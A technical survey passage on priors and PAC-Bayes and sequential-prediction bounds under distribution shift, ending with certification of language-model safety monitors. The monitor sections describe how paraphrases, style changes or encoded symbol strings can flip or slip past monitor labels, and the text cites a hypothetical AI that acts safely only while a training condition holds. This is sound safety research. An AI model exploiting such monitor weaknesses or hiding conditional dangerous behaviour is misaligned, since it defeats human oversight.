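Trained networks tend to have more very large and very small weights than a Gaussian would produce. This suggested replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed one, such as the Laplace or Student-t distribution. Izmailov and colleagues tried both, along with another family of priors, at several scales. Some matched or beat the regularised network on particular corruptions, but all did badly on Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

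The lemma explains why, because it also holds for non-Gaussian priors. A heavier-tailed prior still leaves the weight of a dead pixel at a random value. Suppose 100 dead pixels each take the value 3 in deployment, and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Their combined contribution to a first-layer unit has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3. A Laplace prior with the same variance gives the same result, because the calculation uses only the prior's variance. Shrinking the variance of every weight would reduce the noise but also restrict the weights that the network needs, and none of the Gaussian scales tested closed the gap.

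### Undetermined weights add nothing to the KL divergence

The consequence for PAC-Bayes follows from the chain rule for the KL divergence. As before, let w be independent of V under the prior. For any posterior Q,

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_V‖P_V) + average over V from Q of KL(Q(w|V)‖P(w)).

Here Q_V and P_V are the distributions of the other weights. The last term is zero when the posterior leaves w at its prior and positive otherwise. If w does not affect the loss on any training input, replacing Q(w|V) with P(w) leaves the empirical risk unchanged and never raises the divergence. The posterior that minimises the square-root bound, the kl form or Catoni's bound therefore leaves w at its prior.

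Moving these weights away from the prior can greatly increase the KL divergence. As before, narrowing a weight to a tenth of its prior standard deviation adds 1.8 nats. A network with 100 dead pixels and 256 first-layer units has 25,600 such weights, so narrowing all of them adds about 46,000 nats. With 60,000 examples, this alone would make the complexity term 0.62. Narrowing the weights would make the network more robust to noise but the bound much worse.

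Narrowing the prior in directions that the training data leave undetermined does not change the best bound. The empirical risk has the same distribution under both priors, and the posterior can still equal the prior in those directions, so they add nothing to the KL divergence. If the noise appears in deployment, however, the two priors can lead to very different risks. EmpCov chooses which directions to narrow with the aim of reducing that risk. For a standard PAC-Bayes bound, the input covariance Σ must be estimated from inputs separate from the training sample.

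Lowering the temperature of a Gibbs posterior does not help. Its exponential factor contains only the empirical risk, so w keeps its prior distribution at every temperature. The "cold" posteriors that Izmailov and colleagues tested instead raise the product of the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T. At T = 0.01, this makes the standard deviation of an undetermined weight with a Gaussian prior ten times smaller. These posteriors improved accuracy on some noisy images but reduced it on bright and striped digits.

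Restricting the form of the posterior can offer some protection. Suppose two features are always equal in training, their weights have independent standard Gaussian priors, and the data determine the sum of the weights to within a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the weights keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.4 under the exact posterior. The best approximation with independent Gaussians must give both weights narrow distributions to match the narrow distribution of the sum, which reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.14. The data don't constrain the weight of a dead pixel, so even this approximation leaves that weight at its prior.

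PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are often tighter because the training data leave some combinations of weights loosely determined. In *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Yang, Mao and Chaudhari found that typical datasets let many combinations of weights change greatly without affecting the loss, and used this to compute informative bounds. *Learning Capacity* (2023) describes the PAC-Bayes posterior as spreading out along these combinations, while the data strongly constrain only some others. The spread keeps the posterior's divergence from the prior low, but it makes predictions noisy if deployment inputs vary in ways that the training inputs did not.

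### Later work on priors and shift

Wang and Aitchison showed that EmpCov can be seen as a change to the likelihood instead of the prior. Drawing weights with covariance Σ has the same effect as multiplying the inputs by the square root of Σ and using an ordinary Gaussian prior. This multiplication sets noise on a dead pixel to zero before it reaches any weight.

Wang and Aitchison extended the idea in ShiftMatch, which adjusts the features in every layer so that their averages and spatial correlations on deployment data match those on the training data. The adjustment leaves the training data unchanged, so they could reuse the HMC samples from 2021, which had taken a lot of computation to produce. Under the strongest CIFAR-10 corruptions, ShiftMatch raised the accuracy of the Bayesian ResNet-20 by 24.6 points and that of an ensemble by 12.4, after which the two performed about equally. Unlike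 EmpCov, ShiftMatch needs a batch of inputs with the same corruption, so the gain comes partly from information about the deployment data.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the prior depend on the new input. Their motivating example is a logistic model β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ in which x₂ is always 1/2 in training. The data can determine β₀ + β₂/2, but not how to divide it between the two coefficients. (The paper gives the sum as β₀ + β₂, which would be right if the constant were 1.) When a new input has a different x₂, the division affects the prediction, and the prior changes with the aim of making the model less certain.

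In six image-classification tests, their method was more accurate than three others that adjust uncertainty according to distance from the training data. The tests used small convolutional networks, and a tenth of the training images came from the condition that dominated the test set. The method applies the new prior only to the final layer, after ordinary training has fixed the earlier ones, so the results don't show whether the prior would prevent the first-layer failure that Izmailov and colleagues found.

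Another approach is to specify the prior over the network's functions instead of its weights. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) shows that a network with one wide hidden layer can match a chosen distribution over functions if its activation functions are trainable. A function-space prior could address the dead-pixel problem, for example by favouring functions that do not change when a border pixel does. Its designer would have to specify this behaviour, because matching functions only on ordinary training images would leave it undetermined.

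*Mind the GAP* (2024) uses a prior that favours weights whose functions do well on every group in the data, including rare ones. The method measures performance on each group with a set of labelled examples, so the prior is data-dependent, not structural. It trains a single network to maximise the posterior density instead of drawing weights at random.

### Approximate methods and detection

Many approximate Bayesian methods avoid the failure because they stay close to regularised training. An ensemble, for instance, averages several regularised networks, each of which sets the undetermined weights near zero. In October 2026, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues compared nine approximate methods, all with independent Gaussian priors, on assigning sleep stages to recordings of mice and rats in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution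 shift*. They trained two kinds of network on ordinary laboratory mice and tested them on five datasets with a different genotype, laboratory or species.

Most of the methods beat the single regularised network under shift. The best raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over sleep stages, from 76.0 to 82.5 for one kind of network and from 77.1 to 79.7 for the other. On recordings like the training data, the gains were only 2.2 and 1.4 points. These results fit the explanation from 2021 but don't test it, since Sørensen and colleagues did not sample the exact posterior. They say it is unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging reliably helps under shift.

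The choice of activation function also affects predictions in unseen regions of the input space. In *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), HMC predicted better there with ReLU than with the alternative, particularly in wide networks.

Random weights can help detect a shift, because they make sampled networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs. In the two-feature example, the sampled networks agree when x₂ is 0 and disagree widely when it is 3. The earlier study by Izmailov and colleagues found that the HMC networks that did badly on corrupted photographs were slightly better than ensembles at detecting when images came from other datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) reports a similar advantage over non-Bayesian methods with 5,000 training images or fewer.

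### Large pretrained models

The lemma applies to networks of any size, but exact sampling is impractical for large ones. Wang and Aitchison tested ShiftMatch on a pretrained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, and it improved accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs. But that network was a single trained model, so the test does not show whether a large Bayesian network would fail in the same way.

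An ordinary pretrained model has fixed weights rather than randomly drawn ones, but its undetermined weights can still cause errors if training leaves them at large initial values. When Izmailov and colleagues trained small networks without regularisation, smaller initial weights gave better accuracy on most corruptions. With the usual small initial values, training was competitive under shift even without a penalty on the weights.

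Broad pretraining data should also leave fewer directions undetermined, since a feature that is constant in one narrow dataset may vary in a larger one. Fine-tuning on a narrow task could bring the problem back if the engineer puts a new distribution over the weights. The weights that the new data don't determine would then keep the prior's spread around their pretrained values. If the prior standard deviation were 0.01 instead of the 0.1 used in the earlier calculation, the first-layer noise would be a tenth as large.

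The problem can also arise in later layers. If a unit outputs zero on every fine-tuning example, the fine-tuning data cannot determine its outgoing weights, just as they cannot determine the weights on a dead pixel. This is true even if the unit responded to many inputs during pretraining and does so again in deployment.

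## Prior-based bounds that do not assume identically distributed data

The prior over a dead pixel's weight can determine how a network behaves in deployment, but it does not change the best PAC-Bayes bound. It does affect another family of bounds, which limit the total loss over a sequence of predictions without assuming anything about the source or order of the inputs. However, these bounds require the learner to see the correct label after each prediction and update on it.

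### The mixture bound

For each input, the learner assigns a probability to every label and then receives the correct label. Its log loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct label. The loss is zero if that probability was 100%, 1 bit if it was 50% and 3.3 bits if it was 10%. One bit is 0.69 nats.

Suppose the learner has a list of models, each with a prior weight wᵢ. A Bayesian mixture averages the models' probabilities using their current weights. After each label, it multiplies every model's weight by the probability which that model gave to the label, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Let pᵢ(D) be the product of the probabilities that model i gave to all the correct labels in a sequence D. The same product for the mixture is

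p_mix(D) = Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(D) ≥ wᵢ pᵢ(D),

because no term in the sum is negative. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of model i + log₂(1/wᵢ).

This completes the proof, which Sterkenburg gives in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) for binary sequences. The inequality holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out. The mixture's total loss can exceed model i's by at most the last term, which is the allowance for model i.

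If a model has a prior weight of about one in a million, the mixture's total loss exceeds the model's by at most 20 bits. If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1, its loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits in total. On a two-class task, the mixture loses at least one bit whenever it favours the wrong label, so it makes at most 20 errors, including any after a distribution shift.

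The change of measure in the PAC-Bayes proof gives a more general version of the mixture bound. For any posterior Q, the mixture's total loss is at most the average total loss of models drawn from Q, plus KL(Q‖P). The PAC-Bayes proof also uses concentration and Markov's inequality to estimate future loss from a sample. The mixture bound doesn't need these steps because it compares two losses on the same sequence, so it requires neither identically distributed data nor a failure probability δ.

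### How a structural prior lowers the allowance

In the earlier bird example, rule A uses the bird's shape and rule B uses the background. The rules agree on every training photograph, and deployment reverses the backgrounds. If both rules assign probability 1 to their labels, training leaves their weights unchanged. On the first reversed photograph, the mixture gives the correct label a probability equal to the prior weight on A. Rule B's weight then falls to zero, and the mixture makes no further errors.

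The mixture's total loss therefore equals the allowance for rule A. This is 10 bits if A has a prior weight of 0.001, 1 bit if the weight is 0.5, and 0.0014 bits if it is 0.999. The PAC-Bayes bound for the Gibbs posterior was 2.0% in all three cases. Here, moving prior mass to the right rule directly lowers the limit on loss under shift, however large the shift.

Symmetry can lower the allowance much further. In the counting example with 1,000 inputs in sets of four, a uniform prior over all labellings gives an allowance of 1,000 bits, which is uninformative because a learner that always predicts 50% also loses 1,000 bits. A uniform prior over the invariant labellings cuts the allowance to 250 bits, whatever order the inputs arrive in.

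These gains require the structure to hold in deployment. If the prior gives rule A no weight, the allowance for A is infinite, so the bound compares the mixture only with the remaining models, which may all do badly.

### Errors after training

Suppose the right rule has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, which gives an allowance of 20 bits, and a wrong rule has the remaining weight. Each rule assigns 90% probability to the label it favours. The two rules agree on a million training photographs, so their relative weights do not change. In deployment they disagree on every photograph, and the right rule's label is always correct.

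Each deployment label multiplies the ratio of the right rule's weight to the wrong rule's by 9. The right rule overtakes the wrong one only after seven labels, so the mixture misclassifies the first seven photographs. By then its total loss exceeds the right rule's by 19.7 bits. This excess averages about 0.00002 bits over all the predictions, but all of it came after training.

More rules can produce more errors. Suppose about a million equally weighted rules agree throughout training, and each deployment photograph on which they disagree eliminates half of the remaining rules. The mixture can err at each halving, or about 20 times. These errors may be far apart, because the rules may agree for a year between disagreements. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that a learner that covers every computable source of data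 has no useful guarantee for a particular time step. For independent data from one distribution, by contrast, accuracy typically improves at a rate of 1/√n.

Training reduces the remaining allowance when it provides evidence against wrong rules. The proof also works if it starts on the first day of deployment and uses posterior weights instead of prior weights, so the remaining allowance is log₂(1/posterior weight).

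The guarantee also depends on continued updating. The table compares a mixture that updates after every label with one whose weights the engineer freezes after training. Both again use rules that predict labels with certainty.

| Prior weight on the right rule | Total loss with updating | Loss on 1,000 reversed photographs, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.0014 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
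| 0.001 | 10 bits | 9,966 bits |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 20 bits | 20,000 bits |

The frozen mixture loses the full allowance on every reversed photograph, so its total loss has no limit, although a better prior still lowers the loss on each one. Labels that arrive in batches cause a milder problem, because the mixture can lose the full allowance on every photograph in the first batch. An engineer who deploys a fixed classifier or gets no labels in deployment cannot rely on this guarantee.

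The limit on the number of errors also requires the list to contain a perfect model. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an adversary who always picks the label the learner considers less likely. The learner is then wrong every time, while one of the two trivial rules, "always 0" and "always 1", is right at least half the time. The learner's excess log loss can still be small, because it can state probabilities close to 50%, but this doesn't prevent errors when it has to commit to one label.

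A limit on total loss also does not account for how serious each error is. Ebtekar and colleagues consider an AI system that trains only on safe responses. These responses fit the rule "be safe", but if some condition E held throughout training, they also fit "be safe while E holds, and dangerous otherwise". A learner that gives weight to both rules may respond dangerously when E first fails, even if its total loss stays within a small limit.

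### Solomonoff's version

The mixture bound applies only to models in the list. Solomonoff's universal prior extends the list to every computable predictor, giving a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ to a predictor whose shortest program has K bits. Whatever the data, the mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most about K bits.

According to Chernov and colleagues, if a computable rule determines the whole sequence, the number of errors is at most of the order of the rule's program length. This is the best one can expect with two possible outcomes, because each step gives the learner at most one bit of information about the rule.

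Chernov and colleagues also bound the loss that remains after the learner has seen some data. Up to a constant, this loss is at most the length of the shortest program for the true source given those data, plus the length of the shortest description of the sample size. In their example, every observation is the same random 512 × 512 colour image. The original bound allows about 6.3 million errors, one for each bit of the image, while the new bound allows only a constant number once the learner has seen the image.

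This refinement helps little with the million training photographs. Most numbers near a million take about 20 bits to describe, so the term for the sample size can be as large as the original allowance.

No computer can run the full mixture. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing an outcome to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step of this sequence, so no computable predictor can have a finite allowance for every computable rule.

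Approximations keep part of the guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one that runs all programs in parallel and gives less time to longer ones. It competes with any predictor that is both short and fast, but its running time grows exponentially with the predictor's length, reaching a factor of about a million for a 20-bit predictor.

### A version for neural networks

*From SLT to AIT*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, derives a similar bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks. SLT is singular learning theory, which describes such learning for independent data from one distribution, in the limit of infinite data. AIT is algorithmic information theory, the field to which Solomonoff's work belongs. The post makes these assumptions:

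- The labels are binary, and a program, which may be random, produces each label from its input. The inputs may come from anywhere.
- The learner averages over all parameter settings and updates their weights by Bayes' rule after every label.
- The prior is uniform over a bounded region of parameter space, though the argument also works for other priors, such as Gaussians.

Let f be the function that the network computes at some parameter setting. Let V be the share of the prior's volume taken up by settings whose log-probabilities match those of f to within ε bits on every possible input. Over n predictions,

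total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of f + nε + log₂(1/V).

The proof is the same as for the mixture. Each matching setting loses at most nε bits more than f, and together these settings have prior mass V. The engineer can choose any f and ε for the comparison. A smaller ε reduces the second term but also shrinks V.

The bound holds under distribution shift because it requires a match on every possible input. Singular learning theory uses a similar volume but requires a match only on average over the training distribution. The post concludes that the penalty for requiring a match on all inputs is presumably at least as large.

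Matching a function f on all inputs can take many more bits than matching it on the training inputs. Suppose a model's log-odds are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is a pixel that is always zero in training but can range from −10 to 10 in deployment. The function f ignores x₂, so w₂ should be zero. On the training inputs, every value of w₂ matches f, so w₂ adds no bits. Over a million predictions, keeping nε to one bit requires ε to be one millionth of a bit. With a uniform prior on w₂ between −1 and 1, matching f that closely on all inputs takes about 24 bits.

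If the prior allowed only values between −0.01 and 0.01, the penalty would fall to about 17 bits. The EmpCov prior, which is narrower along such directions, would similarly lower the bound on total loss.

The same calculation suggests that the bound would be loose for ordinary networks. The earlier MNIST example had 25,600 weights on dead pixels. If each needed 24 bits, together they would need about 600,000 bits, and the bound would beat always predicting 50% only after more than 600,000 predictions. Excluding inputs that cannot occur would lower the number of bits, as in the post's example of an image classifier that will never receive pictures above a certain brightness. The post reports no measured values and leaves open how to estimate the number of bits for real networks.

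The bound would be more useful if a uniform prior over parameters favoured simple functions, as Solomonoff's prior does. A uniform prior over fixed-length programs does so automatically. If every program has 1,000 bits but a rule needs only 20, the other 980 can take any value, so 2⁹⁸⁰ programs compute the rule, which is a fraction 2⁻²⁰ of all programs. Similarly, if many of a network's parameters can vary without changing the function it computes, that function takes up a large volume of parameter space.

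The post states two conjectures about how closely the two priors correspond. Both concern programs with limited memory and running time:

- A Bayesian learner over programs predicts about as well as any setting of the network, with an allowance equal to the cost of that setting plus the length of a program that simulates the network.
- A Bayesian learner over the network's parameters predicts about as well as any program, with an allowance equal to the program's length plus the cost of simulating a general-purpose computer on the network.

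The author guesses that something like the first is true, because a program can simulate any network to any precision. The second is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because the post's definition of a network includes a family of polynomials that cannot simulate a general-purpose computer.

The second conjecture may still hold for architectures that can, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. The author tried to prove this but did not succeed, because a short program leaves many neurons unused, and their weights would have to be free to take any value without changing the computation. A strongly negative bias keeps an unused neuron inactive whatever its other weights are, but the bias itself cannot vary freely. Such constructions therefore multiply the program's length by a factor greater than one. With a factor of three, a 20-bit program would have an allowance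 of at least 60 bits.

Even if both conjectures were proved, this learner would still differ from an ordinary trained network. A contributor to the discussion *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* objects that gradient descent, which changes one network in small local steps, is a completely different algorithm from Bayesian updating of a prior over all networks. The bound does not apply to a network trained by gradient descent unless someone shows that the network's predictions are close to the Bayesian ones. Engineers also usually freeze such networks before deployment.

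### Simplicity relative to what is already known

Program length depends on the programming language, and a translator between two languages can easily exceed a 20-bit allowance. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length relative to the information the learner can already look up, which they call the learner's vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out in full, but someone with internet access needs only a one-line command to download it. Similarly, a language that the learner can already look up adds only the length of a pointer to it.

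They concede that nobody can show in advance that the world is simple. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they instead consider the methods a learner could use. Most predictors that exist mathematically are out of reach, such as one whose code happens to contain next year's sporting results. A learner need not match a predictor that nobody could have written. It should aim to do nearly as well as every predictor within reach, which are the ones with short programs given the background.

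The theorem makes this precise. The learner is a Solomonoff mixture whose programs can read the background. Take any rival predictor, and let I be the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would shorten the description of the data for someone who already has the background. Then, on any sequence,

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of the rival + I + a constant.

A rival that stores the next 1,000 results of a fair coin can win by 1,000 bits, but storing unrelated random numbers gives it no advantage, however long they make its code. A rival that an engineer builds from public software and 200 bits of new code can win by at most about 200 bits. A second theorem shows that a short program, even a randomised one, cannot on average produce a rival that contains much more information about the data than the program's length.

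A learner's predictions depend on whether it treats its training data as background or as past observations. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a long run of zeros followed by a 1. A learner that has predicted the whole run becomes almost certain of another zero, while one that starts afresh, with the run as background, still gives a 1 substantial probability. Starting afresh at deployment would therefore protect better against a sudden change. It also gives a separate guarantee for each new episode, but the bound on total excess loss is multiplied by the number of episodes.

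Ebtekar and colleagues cite several critics of the view that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard for learning from data. Leike and Hutter showed earlier that, for sequences of any fixed length, a suitable choice of universal computer can distribute the prior probability in any way. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth adds that different computable approximations do not always converge to the same predictions. Since nobody can run the ideal version, anyone applying the method has to use an approximation, which gives up the universal agreement that made the ideal attractive.

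Sterkenburg raises a related objection, that the mixture is itself not computable. The case for the mixture is that it does nearly as well as any computable method, and the comparison is limited to computable methods because only those are available to us. By that standard, the mixture is not available either.

The relative version addresses the concern about language better than the concern about computation. Two learners with the same background can agree on short pointers to all the languages they know, although a constant that depends on the reference computer remains. Ebtekar and colleagues treat the incomputable learner as an ideal that assumes unlimited computing power, and even this learner may rely on a spurious feature.

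### Online PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory has its own results for data that arrive in sequence. Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, extend the bounds to dependent data, and Haddouche's thesis, *PAC-Bayes Learning From an Optimisation Perspective* (2024), develops the approach. The learner has a new prior Pᵢ at each step, which may depend on all earlier data, and a posterior Qᵢ. For a loss between 0 and 1, a λ fixed in advance and any source of data, with probability at least 1 − δ,

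Σ expected loss of Qᵢ given the past ≤ Σ [observed loss of Qᵢ + KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ)/λ] + λm/2 + ln(1/δ)/λ,

where the sums run over m steps.

If the learner fixes each Qᵢ before seeing example i, it can also use Qᵢ as the prior for that step, which makes the KL terms zero. With the best λ, the remaining terms add up to √(2m ln(1/δ)). For m = 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, this is about 245, or 2.4 percentage points per step.

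This online bound covers ordinary classification error, which the mixture bound handles only in special cases, and it holds under any shift. But its right-hand side includes the loss the learner has already incurred. If the backgrounds reverse and the learner misclassifies 500 photographs, the bound includes those errors. The mixture bound gives a limit on the excess loss before any data arrive. Because the KL terms vanish, a structural prior can tighten the online bound only by changing the predictions.

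The two kinds of guarantee are closely related. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) starts from a classical algorithm that, like the Gibbs posterior, multiplies each model's weight by an exponential penalty on its loss. Converting the algorithm's limit on total loss into a statement about future data essentially gives McAllester's original PAC-Bayes bound. That bound concerns new data from the training distribution, so the conversion reintroduces the assumption of identically distributed data.

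## Use in training and certifying AI safety monitors

A safety monitor is a model that reads another AI system's conversations and labels them safe or unsafe, often so that software can block the unsafe ones. Developers usually train a monitor once and deploy it with fixed weights. It rarely receives correct labels after that, so the online bounds don't apply and the standard PAC-Bayes bound is the one to use. Lamb and colleagues computed such bounds for language-model monitors. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Safety Monitoring*, an ICML 2026 abstract, presents the same method.

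### Bounds for compressed monitors

Lamb and colleagues started from five existing monitors: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each one to a dataset's own definition of unsafe content by training a small adapter. The decoder contains the original monitor, so only the adapter adds to the code length. They compared several kinds of adapter:

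- Ordinary LoRA trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix.
- LoRA-XS splits each pretrained matrix into frozen factors and trains only a 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 matrix between them.
- TinyLoRA replaces that small matrix with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, and trains only one to four weights. In its tied version, all the matrices in a layer share the same weights.
- LoRA-GT, their own method, is tied TinyLoRA with one rounding scale for the whole model.

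With one weight per layer, LoRA-GT gives the larger Llama Guard only 32 trainable numbers. This is the 80-bit adapter described earlier.

After training, they rounded the numbers to 2 or 4 bits and computed a compression bound, equivalent to the kl form, that holds with 95% confidence. The bound limits either the monitor's error rate or its Brier risk, which is the average squared difference between the probability the monitor assigns to a label and the correct value, 1 or 0. Brier risk matters when software blocks a message only if the monitor's probability is above a threshold.

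The table gives error rates for the larger Qwen3Guard. Egida is a set of jailbreak attempts, prompts designed to get a model to produce content it should refuse.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Bound, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
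| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

Ordinary LoRA had a vacuous bound in every case. Its adapters for BeaverTails took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, too many for even 300,000 examples to give a non-vacuous bound. Across the five monitors, the LoRA-GT bounds were 36–40% on Egida and 17–23% on BeaverTails.

The Brier bounds on Egida were between 0.31 and 0.34. These are not vacuous, but they are higher than 0.25, the Brier risk of a useless monitor that always answers "50%". The bounds on BeaverTails were between 0.13 and 0.16, which is informative.

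### Shorter adapters, tighter bounds

Lamb and colleagues' main finding is that more compressible adapters get tighter guarantees. LoRA-GT had the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of monitor, dataset and loss, and in 39 of them, ranking the adapters by code length gave the same order as ranking them by bound. The size of the underlying monitor mattered less.

Shorter adapters get tighter bounds partly because code length is a term in the formula. They usually made more errors in these experiments, so a tighter bound does not show that an adapter is more accurate. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than ordinary LoRA's. Most of the accuracy loss came from training so few parameters, rather than from rounding them.

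Choosing a monitor by its bound can also reduce accuracy. For the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, the LoRA-GT setting with the tightest bound (39.4%) had a test error of 20.4%, while the setting that did best on a validation set had a bound of 56.8% but a test error of 16.8%. The difference is only about seven errors on 196 test examples. Averaged over the four datasets, the two ways of choosing gave similar test errors, 21.7% and 20.9%.

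The best amount of compression depended on the sample size. Rounding to 2 bits usually gave tighter bounds on the two small datasets, while 4 bits worked better on the two large ones, where a shorter code saves less. Rounding to 2 bits raised the average loss on the training sample by 0.125 with the simplest choice of scale and by 0.065 with a scale found by search.

As with data-dependent priors, an ordinary held-out test was often competitive. The test bound became tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound once Lamb and colleagues held out about 10% of the two small datasets (only about 79 examples for Egida) or 1% of Aegis. BeaverTails also comes with 33,396 separate test examples, on which the larger Qwen3Guard with ordinary LoRA had an error of 14.1%. This implies an upper bound of about 15% on its true error, which is lower than LoRA-GT's 16.9%, although the PAC-Bayes bound for ordinary LoRA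 is vacuous.

Lamb and colleagues tested their monitors only on examples from the same datasets as the training examples, and they describe distribution shift as beyond the scope of the work. The bound no longer applies if the monitored system, its settings, its system prompt or its users' prompts change. BeaverTails, for example, contains responses from a single model, Alpaca-7B, so bounds computed on it do not cover any other model's responses.

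Even a bound that covers several models may not hold if their proportions change. The Egida responses come from ten models. If each wrote a tenth of them, a monitor with an overall error rate of 5% could be wrong on half of one model's responses. If that model became the only one in use, the monitor's error rate would rise to 50%. With a labelled sample from the new distribution, the engineer could test the existing monitor directly.

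### A procedure for a known shift

If the engineer knows what is likely to change, she can choose a structural prior that accounts for it. The table gives a procedure for a monitor that should ignore wording, language and format.

| Step | For this monitor | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Name what may change | Users may write in other languages, use slang or paste text as a table | None, because the list may be incomplete |
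| Choose a structure that should survive | The correct label depends on meaning alone | None, because this is an assumption about the labels |
| Fix the prior | Choose the text cleaner, translator and adapter code before seeing the sample | None by itself, but the bound requires it |
| Train | Fit the labels and penalise different answers to the same content | None, but the bound allows any training method |
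| Compute the bound | Combine training error and code length | Limits risk on the training distribution |
| Test on changed data | Label conversations in new languages, styles and formats | Limits risk on the distribution that produced the test |

Format is the easiest of the three to handle. Suppose a fixed program removes markup, extra spaces and unusual characters from each conversation x before the monitor reads it. The monitor's answer is then g(c(x)), where c(x) is the cleaned conversation, and its loss depends only on the cleaned text and the correct label. If deployment changes the format but not the joint distribution of cleaned text and label, the risk stays the same, so the bound covers deployment without a shift term, as it did for changes of orientation. The program adds nothing to the code length because the engineer fixed it in advance.

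The assumption about labels can still be wrong. If the program deletes a long string of symbols that encodes a harmful request, the cleaned conversation will look safe.

For language, she could translate every conversation into English with a fixed translator. This would make the monitor exactly invariant to language only if every version of a conversation had the same translation. In practice the translations will differ in wording, so the monitor also has to ignore paraphrase. No simple program reduces all paraphrases to one form.

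Existing monitors are sensitive to paraphrase. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a monitor scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 0.98 safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as 0.41. For half the responses that the larger Llama Guard confidently rated unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the label.

Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned monitors to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. They first used the average score as the target. Labels then rarely changed between paraphrases, but this was partly because training pushed all scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. They got better results with a more cautious target, which is below the middle of the scores unless a few unusually low ones stand out. For the larger Llama Guard, the share of responses whose label changed fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, averaged over three confidence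 levels, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

They also carried out the last step of the procedure, testing styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. The table gives the share of responses with at least one label change for two of the monitors.

| Monitor | Original rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, larger | confidently unsafe | 58.3% | 37.0% |
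| Llama Guard 3, larger | confidently safe | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, larger | confidently unsafe | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, larger | confidently safe | 18.9% | 26.9% |

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalise, but the results for these two monitors are mixed. The comparison is also imperfect because training changes which responses fall into each group.

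When a monitor is only approximately invariant to rewriting, the engineer can measure how often its answer changes. Suppose every deployment conversation is a rewritten version of one from the training distribution, with the same correct label. She can then add to the bound the fraction ε of pairs, each an original conversation and its rewrite, on which the monitor changes its answer. The same method extends a compression bound to the original model. If the answer changes on 50 of 1,000 fresh unlabelled pairs, ε is below about 6.3% with 95% confidence. Adding this to the 17.8% bound for Aegis would give 24.1%, with 90% confidence overall. The pairs must come from the kind of rewriting that occurs in deployment.

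A stricter method includes the rewrites in the loss. The engineer could use a fixed program to rewrite every training conversation ten ways, and set the loss to 1 if the monitor misjudges any version. Each conversation with its rewrites still counts as one example, so the PAC-Bayes conditions hold. The bound then limits how often the monitor misjudges at least one version. It therefore covers a user who picks the worst of the ten rewrites, provided that rewriting doesn't change the correct label. Neither Lamb and colleagues nor Pinneri and Louizos computed such a bound.

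LoRA-GT's preference for short codes is also a structural prior, but it does not target any of these changes. A monitor with an 80-bit adapter may be just as sensitive to wording as one with a longer adapter.

### Open questions from the Alignment Project

In the *Learning Theory* agenda of its Alignment Project, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks whether researchers can give "a PAC-Bayes or compressive bound on remaining jailbreak probability". UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

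Lamb and colleagues' Egida result is a step towards a bound on how often jailbreak attacks succeed, but it instead bounds how often a monitor mislabels responses to a fixed collection of jailbreak attempts. Those errors include false alarms.

Such a bound would need a very large sample. Lamb and colleagues' formula gives a failure rate of at most 8.4% for a system with an 80-bit code that resisted all 792 attacks. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 730,000 attacks without a failure. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. An attacker who invents a new method also changes the distribution, so the bound no longer applies.

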